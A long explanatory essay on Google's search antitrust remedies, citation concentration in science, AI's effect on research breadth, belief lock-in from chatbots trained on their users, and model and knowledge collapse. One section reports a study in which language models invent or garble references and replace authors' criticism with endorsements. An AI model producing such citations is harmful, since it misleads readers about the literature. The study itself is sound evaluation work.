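In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data, and to syndicate search results to them, which lets rivals show Google's results in their own services. He also banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine and AI products. According to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*, he refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android, and he let it keep paying for default placement. He also declined to require choice screens. That December, he limited default contracts to one year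 so that rivals could bid more often.

AI companies had barely featured in the 2024 ruling, but they were central to this one. Mehta wrote that investors' money and new chatbots had created the first real prospect in over a decade that a product could challenge Google. He saw this as a reason to be cautious about breaking up the company. He also wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI, so he allowed AI companies to qualify for the data. He feared that banning the payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them, such as Mozilla.

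By Allcott and colleagues' estimates, Mehta required one of the weakest remedies, data sharing, and left in place the payments that keep people from trying other engines. But their data-sharing estimate is for Bing, which already has a lot of data. If each doubling of data helps equally, a company with a thousandth of Google's data would benefit from about ten doublings, compared with four for Bing. *Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) cites a hopeful precedent. In 1956, the telephone company AT&T agreed to license its patents for free, including those on the transistor, and later research credited this with a 12 percent increase in innovation relative to unlicensed patents in the same technology class. But the transistor patents let other firms make entirely new products, while click data mostly helps them improve a product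 that Google already offers.

### The appeals and the delay

Both sides appealed. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case argue that without such a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). In its last brief, in October, Google maintained that it had earned its position (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, 2026). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

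The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but Google did not have to share any data at first. MacRumors reported that, as of May, the five-member technical committee overseeing the work had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for a qualified competitor. The data-sharing and syndication remedies were still not ready on 30 October, when Mehta expressed concern about the delay at a hearing (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

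In July 2026, the European Commission went further than the American remedy by ordering Google to share search data with rival engines and AI chatbots from January 2027. The order was made under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition with the largest platforms. Cooper and Arnao had written in June that the American remedy covered a much narrower range of data. Google has asked an EU court to overturn the order and suspend it in the meantime, according to Cybernews' *Google takes EU to court over data access*.

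Google objects mainly on grounds of privacy, and this objection is hardest to resolve for rare queries. A search for a neighbour's name and an illness could identify someone even without an account attached. But rivals also have the least data of their own on rare queries. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission rejected an approach that would have removed more than 90% of distinct queries. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that the order still suppresses some rare ones. As anonymisation removes more queries, the shared data becomes closer to what Bing already has.

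### Whether chatbots loosen the lock-in

Chatbots have already led large numbers of people to try another way of finding information, which choice screens could not do. In May 2025, Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time in 22 years, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. In its appeal, Google argues that AI companies should not get its data because they are "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history".

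But a chatbot needs a search engine to answer questions about current events. It looks up documents and bases its answer on them, which engineers call grounding. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that Google had turned down OpenAI's request to use its search technology, and that OpenAI was years away from answering 80 percent of queries with its own. People can leave Google's search page quite easily, but the companies they switch to may still need an index and data like Google's.

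The American and European remedies treat this problem differently. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the technical committee told Mehta that Google could syndicate results to AI companies while blocking them from grounding answers in those results. With that restriction, a chatbot could show users Google's links but not write an answer from them. The European order allows grounding but not the general training of AI models, according to Southern.

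Google can also use its old defaults to introduce people to its new products. Someone who has never changed the search engine on her phone now sees Google's AI summaries without choosing them, and Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that many people stay with a product because they are used to it. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini assistant, but it does not stop Google from putting its own AI at the top of its search page. The Commission has ordered Google to open 11 features on Android phones to rival assistants, according to The Standard's *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals*. From July 2027, users in the EU should be able to call up another company's assistant by voice, as they now can with "hey Google", though they will still have to set it up themselves.

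## Scientific literature: how search, citation counts and AI tools steer research

Google uses clicks to judge which pages people want. Scientists have long used citations similarly, treating a paper that many others cite as worth reading. They need some shortcut like this. OpenAlex, an open index of research, held 265.7 million papers in March 2025. A scientist who read one paper an hour, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for 40 years would read 80,000, or 0.03 percent of the total.

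Citations also affect careers, because universities count them when judging researchers. Scientists who cite a paper because it is famous reward its authors and make it easier for the next reader to find. The Music Lab experiment tested this kind of cumulative advantage with songs. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, wrote or co-wrote three prominent studies arguing that such habits narrow science, so the studies are less independent than they may look.

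### Online journals and narrower citation

The first of these studies, *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008), combined a database of 34 million articles with records of which journal issues were online between 1998 and 2005. Evans compared each journal with itself as more of its issues went online, so lasting differences between journals could not explain the result.

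Evans's model predicted that putting five more years of a typical journal's issues online, both free and through commercial archives, would cut the number of its articles cited in a year from 600 to 200. Scientists would also cite more recent work. Evans blamed the switch from browsing to searching. People looking for an article in a print library had to leaf past others, some of which turned out to be useful. An online search takes them straight to the article, and its links lead to work that is already widely cited. He suggested that "poor indexing" had been one of the chief values of print.

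Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) replied within months, in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, that citations were in fact spreading across more papers. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received in the first few years after publication. In 1990, the most-cited 24 percent of new medical papers received 80 percent of the citations. By 2005, that share of citations was spread across 33 percent of papers. Citations also spread out in the natural and social sciences, but the humanities showed no trend.

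This does not directly refute Evans, who also found that scientists were citing more distinct articles every year. He claimed that they would have cited even more if journals had not gone online. Larivière and colleagues admitted that they had not tested the effect of online access, but they argued that an effect that doesn't show up in the overall figures must be marginal or an error of method. Their point about its size is reasonable, because if going online had cut the number of cited articles by two-thirds, something else would have had to triple it just to keep it level. A small narrowing effect is easier to reconcile with both sets of data.

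Citations are also an incomplete record of what researchers read. Open Access News (2008) suggested that researchers with online access might look at more articles but cite fewer, perhaps because wider reading helped them find the most relevant ones.

### Why crowded fields keep citing the same papers

Chu and Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), looked at the number of papers instead of the technology for finding them. They used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers, published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers per year, a larger share of its citations went to papers already at the top. Their figures for electrical and electronic engineering show the pattern:

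| Papers published that year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations going to the top 1% | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

A paper in the top 0.1 percent thus went from receiving 15 times the average number of citations to receiving 57 times the average.

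The same papers also stayed at the top. In fields with about 100,000 new papers a year, the most-cited papers on average received as many citations each year as the year before. Annual citations to papers just outside the top 1 percent fell by about 17 percent a year, a rate that would leave them at 16 percent of their original level after a decade.

Larivière and colleagues had found that citations were becoming less concentrated, but they compared papers of the same age. Chu and Evans counted each year's citations to papers of every age. Citations can therefore spread more evenly among new papers while old classics receive a growing share of the total.

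Chu and Evans propose two explanations. The first is that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of a famous paper, which they cite to show where theirs belongs.

A simple calculation shows why the famous papers in a large field would be old. Suppose every scientist in a field reads 200 new papers a year, chosen at random. If the field publishes 1,000 a year, any two colleagues will have read about 40 of the same papers. If it publishes 100,000, they will usually have none in common. They can still discuss the classics they read as students, but hardly any new paper will be known to enough people to become a classic.

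The second explanation is that new ideas keep each other from spreading when they arrive too quickly. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall too fast, many small avalanches collide and none spreads far. Similarly, a promising idea may reach only a few research groups before they turn to the next idea.

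This account differs from the Pólya urn, where a lead builds up gradually, and their data fit it on that point. For papers published in 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1 percent, the predicted median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in a field with 100,000. Successful papers in the largest fields seem to need wide attention right away, because they rarely build it up through one reader telling another.

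Large fields also tend to be old, so age could explain the pattern instead. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that a young field might try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it. They cannot rule this out, although they found that size had an effect beyond that of time. They also found that experienced scientists cited the classics more as their fields grew, so the training of newcomers cannot fully explain the change.

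### How AI-assisted research differs from the rest

In the third study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues investigated what happens when scientists use AI in their research. They examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics.

The researchers trained a language model called BERT to identify which of 41 million papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, as examples of AI work. They then used the model to find other publications that mostly carried AI work, and trained it again on those. On a sample labelled by human experts, it scored 0.875 on a measure that accounts for both papers wrongly flagged and papers missed. A classifier would get that score if,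 for example, 87.5 percent of the papers it flagged used AI and it flagged 87.5 percent of the papers that did. It could not identify papers that used AI but did not mention it in the title or abstract.

The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent. Most of the period studied was before chatbots, and the most common methods included older statistical tools such as support vector machines. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers from 2023 to early 2025 but call that part of the analysis preliminary.

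Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior researchers who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

These gains probably overstate how much AI helped them. Hao and colleagues counted junior scientists as AI users if any of their papers used AI, which is more likely for people who publish more. If 2 percent of papers used AI purely at random, a scientist with 5 papers would have a 10 percent chance of counting as a user, and one with 50 papers a 64 percent chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had helped nobody. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, so this effect is unlikely to explain all of it, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

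### Measuring the range of topics

To measure how much ground a group of papers covers, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. The numbers act as coordinates, so papers on similar subjects end up close together. For each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found the average position, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

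knowledge extent = largest distance between any paper and the average position

They did the same for 1,000 papers that did not use AI and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

This measure uses only the farthest paper, so it ignores how the others are spread. For example, five papers on a line at positions 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 have the same average (5) and extent (5) as five at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, although three papers in the first group sit close together. Hao and colleagues therefore also measured entropy, which reflects how evenly papers are distributed across topics. AI papers had lower entropy, which means they clustered more. Some of the clustering may come from shared vocabulary, since two abstracts that describe training a neural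 network will resemble each other even if one is about skin cancer and the other about heart failure.

A larger problem is that the study's summary describes AI adoption as shrinking the range of topics scientists study. The measurement compares AI papers with other papers, which doesn't show whether science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would without AI. If a thousand chemists began using AI on one popular problem and everyone else carried on as before, the AI papers would cover a narrow range, but chemistry would lose topics only if those chemists had abandoned other work.

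### Whether AI causes the narrowing or follows the data

Hao and colleagues examined why AI is used more in some research topics than in others. They found that its use was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relation to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. AI may be drawing scientists towards questions with plenty of data. A less worrying explanation is that scientists already working on those questions adopt AI because it suits their work.

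Following individual scientists would help show whether AI draws researchers to data-rich topics or is simply adopted where data is already plentiful. If it draws them, scientists who start using AI should move towards those topics more than similar colleagues who have not started. Otherwise, they should stay on the topics they already study. A release of new data on a neglected topic would provide another test. If AI tools steer researchers, AI users should move to that topic from others. If not, researchers already working on it should write most of the new AI papers.

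The study also contains evidence that AI does not simply narrow research. Papers that cite an AI paper cover a range 3.46 percent wider than papers that cite a non-AI paper, but they cite one another 22 percent less. For example, if ten papers citing a typical non-AI paper had 9 citations among themselves, ten papers citing an AI paper would have about 7. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, whose members may duplicate one another's work without noticing.

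A useful tool could produce the same pattern harmlessly. AlphaFold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was trained on known protein structures to predict unknown ones. A cancer researcher and a plant biologist might both cite it but have no reason to cite each other. AlphaFold needed a field rich in data, as one would expect from the study, but it also gave other researchers predicted structures for proteins that no one had examined in the laboratory. Researchers have also used AI to control the shape of plasma in fusion reactors and to find faster ways to multiply matrices. Counting topics gives these results no extra weight for solving problems that people had struggled with.

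### References that language models suggest

Scientists now also use language models to find and write references. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models strongly favoured already highly cited papers from prestigious publications. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that models preferred papers that develop existing ideas to papers that disrupt them. But the recommended papers were, on average, less cited than the field's important literature, so the models were not simply recommending the classics.

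Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison with human authors in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed each sentence that cited other work. They then gave six models, all older than today's leading ones, the sentences before and after the gap, the paper's title and a few other details, and instructed them to write a replacement with the same number of real references. Another model classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, criticising or contrasting with it, or just mentioning it.

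| Who chose the references | References found in a large database | Critical or contrasting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 86.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.9% | 17% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 71.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.6% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 47.6% | 13% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 39.5% | 11% |

The database also lacked 13 percent of the human authors' references, so a missing reference is not necessarily invented. But it lacked a further 16 percent of GPT-5.1's, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' behaviour, such as making up papers or garbling their details.

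The models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people had chosen for the same purpose. The preference was strongest in supporting sentences and much weaker in critical ones, where two models picked less-cited papers than people did. The researchers dropped references they could not find, which may exaggerate the preference, because a model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right. However, a scientist who checks references and deletes the false ones would end up with the same skewed list.

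The change in tone may matter more than the fame of the papers. When the human author was critical, the models kept the criticism only 35 to 51 percent of the time, and 12 to 31 percent of the time they wrote an endorsement instead. They rarely replaced an endorsement with criticism. Letting GPT-5.1 search the web made almost no difference. Someone new to a field who relied on such text could miss that experts dispute a method.

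The models did cite more widely in one respect. They cited a paper's authors or their recent co-authors in at most 1.6 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 10 percent for the human authors. Liu and colleagues suggest that models could introduce scientists to work outside their own circle. But the models were not given the authors' names, so they had little basis for favouring them or their colleagues. An assistant with access to its user's name and earlier papers might behave differently.

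### When concentration becomes harmful lock-in

Scientists may cite the same papers because those papers are useful. According to Chu and Evans, the most-cited article in molecular biology has held that position every year since 1982. It describes a way of measuring how much protein is in a sample. Biologists can keep using a reliable method while their field advances, and Chu and Evans agree that it would be hard to call molecular biology stagnant.

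To show harmful lock-in, researchers would need evidence that a neglected line of work would have repaid more attention. Past success is a poor guide to this, as some invented figures show:

| | Popular topic | Neglected topic |
|---|---|---|
| Teams now working on it | 100 | 2 |
| Useful results per team | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Extra useful results from one more team | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average team achieves more in the popular topic, but an additional team would achieve three times as much in the neglected topic as in the popular one. Science as a whole loses if scientists keep joining the popular topic under these conditions. Joining it would be the right choice if an additional team would achieve more there.

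A funder could estimate the bottom row by choosing at random among good proposals on both kinds of topic and comparing the results some years later. It could not judge the results by citations, because a popular topic has more people available to cite any paper on it. It would have to check whether other laboratories could repeat the findings, or whether anyone had used them.

Even if the neglected topic proved better, a scientist might not gain by moving to it. Liebowitz and Margolis expected owners to rescue better technologies, but nobody owns a neglected scientific idea in that way. A scientist who champions one hopes for recognition, which depends on other scientists noticing. Chu and Evans make a related point about the large number of papers published. A scientist who published less while others did not would damage their own career and those of their students. They suggest that universities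 reward fewer and deeper papers, and that the most prestigious journals reserve space for work less rooted in the classics. Universities and journals can change the rewards for many scientists at once, but they would still need a way to recognise a good new idea before others cite it.

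## Chatbots that learn from their users: models and evidence of belief lock-in

A language model that favours famous papers can also influence later models, if scientists accept its suggestions when writing papers and developers then train on those papers. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the same feedback loop can reinforce opinions. People tell a chatbot what they think, and developers train the next version on what people have written. The new version repeats those views to its users, who mistake it for an independent source and become more confident in what they already believed. Qiu and colleagues predict that a population in this loop will eventually converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

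A recommender could lead different users towards different views, but most chatbots learn from all their users together, so they would draw everyone towards the same views. Qiu and colleagues expect that giving each person a separate model would make the echo chamber smaller without removing it.

### How people come to count the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 people want to know how long a new kind of battery lasts. In every round, each of them tests one battery, and the results vary at random around the true average. Each person also tells a chatbot their current estimate and how confident they are in it. The chatbot combines everyone's estimates and sends the combined estimate back to them.

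In the model, confidence works like the number of tests behind an estimate. A user who combines her own estimate with the chatbot's gives each a weight in proportion to its confidence:

new estimate = (own confidence × own estimate + λ₂ × chatbot's confidence × chatbot's estimate) / (own confidence + λ₂ × chatbot's confidence)

Here λ₂ is the user's trust in the chatbot. At 1 she accepts its stated confidence in full, and at 0.2 she treats five of its tests as worth one of her own. λ₁ is the corresponding weight the chatbot gives each user.

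This formula counts some tests more than once, because the chatbot's estimate rests partly on the user's own tests and on other users' estimates, which already include what the chatbot told them earlier. Nobody in the model subtracts these repeats. The formula would be correct if the chatbot's estimate rested on tests the user had not yet counted.

The effect is easiest to see by following a single test. If both trust values are 0.05, the test enters the chatbot's estimate as 0.05 of a test and returns to each user as 0.0025. The 100 users have together gained 0.25 of a test, which they treat as new and report back to the chatbot. Each round trip therefore multiplies the total by:

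(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

*N* includes the chatbot and the 100 users, so it is 101 here. The multiplier is 0.25 when both trust values are 0.05 and 4 when both are 0.2. The table shows how much weight each user adds for one stranger's test.

| Round trip | Trust values of 0.05 | Trust values of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.00004 | 2.56 |
| Total | 0.003 | 3.4 |

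At the lower trust values, the repeats soon die out. All tests eventually count about equally, their errors cancel, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. At the higher values, after four round trips, each user has counted every other user's single test 3.4 times and their own 4.4 times.

Early tests also permanently outweigh later ones, because a test's weight quadruples with every round trip it has been in circulation. In the long run, tests from the first round trip make up 75 percent of the group's estimate, and all tests after the fifth make up less than 0.1 percent. If the first batteries were unusually good, the group will permanently overestimate how long batteries last, while its confidence grows exponentially. Qiu and colleagues prove that this lock-in begins when the multiplier passes 1. At exactly 1, people still reach the truth but are too confident along the way.

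Their printed theorem mistakenly states that, above the threshold, each person's private estimate fails to reach the truth. The private estimate is only the average of that person's own tests, so it approaches the truth whatever the chatbot does. They must have meant the combined estimate, which is the one used in the appendix proof.

### What would break the loop

The result depends on users never accounting for the feedback loop between their beliefs and the chatbot's answers. If people told the chatbot only what they had found out for themselves, no evidence would be counted twice, and the chatbot would be a useful way to pool evidence. In practice, someone who picked up an opinion from a chatbot last year may not remember where it came from.

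*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes how developers could train models to keep their predictions stable when a conversation only relays old evidence, and to update them when the evidence is new. This training reduced amplification in a simulated feedback loop, and comparisons with control models indicated that it had not just made the model reluctant to update. But a model can discount relayed claims only if it can tell which claims are relayed.

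Users in the lock-in model keep gathering their own evidence, but they never trust the chatbot less when its answer disagrees with that evidence. Someone who has tested a hundred batteries would probably start to doubt a chatbot that kept giving a very different figure. The appendix allows trust to change, but only slowly, and only if it stays high enough to keep the multiplier above 1. It therefore doesn't cover people who lose trust after a chatbot misleads them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that models gain without human data, could counteract lock-in, but they leave open how strong these effects are.

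The size of the group matters even more. With 100 users, the multiplier passes 1 when both trust values are above 0.1. With a million, they need only be above 0.001. If trust stays the same as the group grows, lock-in looks almost inevitable for a popular chatbot. But Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust tends to fall in larger groups, since a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with 5 friends.

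If the chatbot averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, each of 100 users has a weight of 1/100, and the multiplier is λ₂. Beliefs would then lock in only if users trusted the chatbot more than themselves. The same is true of a personal model with one user, unless the model trusts its user more than itself. Adding up confidence is right when reports are independent, but averaging is safer when people may be repeating each other. It is unclear which method the training of a real chatbot resembles more. Developers also can't look up either trust value as a setting.

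### Agreement on the wrong answer

Averaging doesn't guarantee a good result either. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one piece of evidence and then listen only to one another and to an AI system. Each person's weights on these sources add up to one, so confidence cannot grow without limit. Everyone ends up with the same belief, but it can differ from the average of the original evidence, which would be the best estimate.

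For example, suppose four people start with estimates of 10, 10, 10 and 30, so the best estimate is the average, 15. They give each other equal weight and settle on 15. They then start using an AI system that learns only from the first three, because the fourth never posts online. The system learned from their original estimates, so it starts at 10. In each round, every person moves a fifth of the way towards the system's answer, while the system moves a fifth of the way towards the three people's average. All four people end up at 12.5, so the fourth person's evidence has lost half its influence, although nobody distrusted it.

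Developers could try to correct this by giving more weight to people who post less, but they don't know exactly who listens to whom or how much people rely on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues found that if the system updates slowly enough, there is a range of training weights that improves on having no AI across all the plausible networks. If it updates too quickly, it keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced, and no range of weights helps in every case.

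They also compared one global system with several local ones, each learning from people who know about a particular topic. The local systems improved learning in every case studied, even with fast updating, because an error on one topic did not spread to others. Replacing them with a global system made beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the loop works with opinions expressed in words. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 users and an authority that all of them consulted. The researchers took four opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, including the claim that a shrinking population would be good for future generations. In each round, the authority received views from the group and generated its own, and the simulated users updated theirs. Another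 model placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1.

On all four topics, the group lost most of its variety and converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. The researchers report the same pattern in eight runs.

The simulated users' instructions made this outcome more likely. They described the authority as an expert and assigned each user a level of trust in it, such as "moderately high". They also required users to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. A real person who thought a shrinking population had both good and bad effects could stay near the middle, but these users had little room to do so.

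The simulation also did not test whether the users' final views were hard to change, because the users never received new evidence against them. Qiu and colleagues name this test as a next step. Without it, the simulation is evidence that a shared authority can make opinions more alike, which is a weaker claim than lock-in.

### What people wrote to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree that branches from broad groups into specific concepts. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

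They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and a score of 0 means they are all identical. If the tree held a million concepts and the smallest branch containing both members of a pair typically held a thousand, the score would be 0.5.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. They suggest that people may have divided their tasks between the two models, but do not think this fully explains the difference.

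A simple trend could have many causes, so the researchers also looked at when the website switched to new model versions. If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when users start using a version trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches they could study. But for the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures showed a clear fall, and one of the others pointed upwards.

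Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1 percent of users to check whether the change came from new users arriving. All six estimates pointed to lower diversity after version switches, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure's was not (*p* = 0.07). They call their evidence "early-stage" and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

Even a clear drop would not show that the new versions had learned from their users, because a version that was better at some tasks might attract more requests of one kind, whatever its training data. The measure also records the subjects people raise, not their opinions about them. If one user argues for gun control and another argues against it, they would count as identical because they mention the same concepts. Someone who stops asking about religion may not have changed her beliefs.

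The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in WildChat date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer models may behave differently. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a measure of whether a model becomes entrenched in its own opinion as it reasons. A rational reasoner should not be able to predict which way its confidence will move. If a model starts 70 percent confident in a range of claims and reliably ends up at 80 percent after reasoning, it is favouring its first impression over the evidence. The measure tests one model on its own, so it could reveal a tendency that would strengthen the loop, but it could not show that the loop exists.

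A company with its own chatbot could test the loop directly by randomly assigning some users to a version trained without recent conversations. It would then need to ask both groups what they believe, show them good evidence against those beliefs, and see whether one group was slower to change its mind.

### Different problems that all reduce variety

A fall in diversity can have several causes besides locked-in beliefs, and researchers often discuss them together:

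| Problem | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answers | Different models, or repeated requests to one model, give similar answers | Ask many models the same question many times |
| Model collapse | Models trained on earlier models' output lose rare material | Train several generations and test each on human text |
| Knowledge collapse | People encounter or create less knowledge | Track what people publish, read and know |
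| Locked-in beliefs | People hold a confident belief that new evidence no longer changes | Show them good contrary evidence |

These problems can occur separately. Every chatbot may give the same correct date for a battle, and that uniformity is harmless. A model can lose rare words without its users' opinions becoming less varied. People can lock in a false belief about one subject while the models they use remain diverse on every other subject.

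### Why models give similar answers

Models can give uniform answers even without feedback from users. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, review research on "generative monoculture", in which a model's answers vary less than the material it learned from. They report that Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give very similar answers. Wright and colleagues (2026) found that 27 models produced a much narrower set of claims than basic web searches did.

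Earlier studies mostly attribute the loss of variety in models' answers to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Some of this loss can be good, because removing false or abusive answers also reduces variety. Peter and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should identify which ideas disappear as well as measure how much variety is lost.

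They asked 29 models for the best solutions to climate change, using 64 versions of the question and asking each version 50 times. They then sorted the solutions in the 92,800 answers into 48 topics. For eight model families whose developers had released both an early and a post-trained version, they could compare how often each topic came up before and after post-training. The 29 models also included fast, cheaper ones from leading companies as of early 2026, so the work is more up to date than WildChat. They found a model specialised in climate can help preserve a broader range of solutions.

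This method can show that a solution has disappeared from the answers, but someone still has to judge whether the solution was any good. The early versions are also an imperfect standard, because they are only a compressed record of what people wrote.

### Model collapse: copies that lose facts or go out of date

Training on a model's own output adds another source of loss. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained very simple language models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then trained each new generation on text from the last. After twelve generations without fresh text, only 20 percent of the rare words remained. If one generation's output happened to omit a rare word, the next generation could not learn it. When 10 percent of each generation's training text was fresh, 49 percent of the rare words remained, and when half was fresh, 86 percent did.

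Keeping all the earlier text preserved every rare word. Real developers can also keep their old data, so they are unlikely to replace all of it, as happened in the worst of these tests. But old data can't show what has changed since people wrote it.

Le tested outdated facts separately with OPT-125m, a small model from 2022. He invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved some of them to other cities between generations. The table shows average results over the later generations when 30 percent of each generation's text was fresh.

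| How each generation started | Correct if nobody moved | Correct if 40% moved each time | Gave an old address if 40% moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| From the previous generation | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| From the original model, with only fresh text | 55% | 53% | At most 3% |

Building on the previous generation helped a great deal when nobody moved, because the model accumulated addresses. When people moved often, it also accumulated outdated ones. The models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. Still, copying can make a model wrong in two ways, and more copies of old text fix only one of them.

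Selecting the most plausible output can worsen the loss of rare words. When Le kept only the half of OPT's text that the model rated most likely, 5 percent of rare words survived, compared with 57 percent when he kept a random half. A developer who filtered for plausible text could therefore remove unusual material along with the mistakes.

### Knowledge collapse as a narrowing of what people see

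Andrew Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" for a gradual narrowing of the information available to people. Peter and colleagues, who quote his definition, attribute it to the uniformity and convenience of chatbot answers. Asking a chatbot takes less effort than going to a library, so people become less likely to come across anything outside its usual answers.

Suppose nine in ten history books give one explanation for a war and the tenth gives another. A student who reads a few of them has some chance of finding the second explanation. If a chatbot always gives the most typical answer, a student who relies on it will never see the second one. That explanation remains in the books, but fewer people learn about it and write about it, so the next model has less text about it to learn from.

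### Knowledge collapse as a loss of effort

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the same term for a different process, in which people stop adding to a shared stock of knowledge. In its economic model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, and knowledge of the particular situation, such as how much risk one investor can afford.

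People often gain general knowledge while working on a specific problem. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient, but may also notice something that helps other doctors. She does all the work but receives only part of the benefit. If an AI system accurately recommends what to do for the patient, she has less reason to do this work, and without it the wider observation is lost. Her decision may still be better than it would have been without AI, but doctors and AI systems will later have less general knowledge to draw on.

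*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model that helps show when the decline would stop. In each period, some general knowledge is lost and people's effort adds some back. As an invented example, suppose a field has 80 units of knowledge, loses a tenth of them every year and gains 8 from people's work, so the stock stays at 80. If AI reduces that work by a quarter, the yearly gain falls to 6 and the stock declines towards 60.

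If people keep working at this rate, the decline stops there. But a smaller stock of general knowledge makes individual effort less useful, so people may work even less. If the gain has fallen to 4 by the time the stock reaches 60, the stock will fall toward 40 instead. In the original model, this can repeat until no general knowledge is left.

For collapse to occur, the AI system's recommendations must be accurate enough and people's effort must be elastic enough, meaning that they cut it sharply when AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi define this elasticity as the percentage fall in effort for each 1 percent rise in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 80 to 88 percent, a 10 percent increase, and people make 20 percent less effort, the elasticity is 2.

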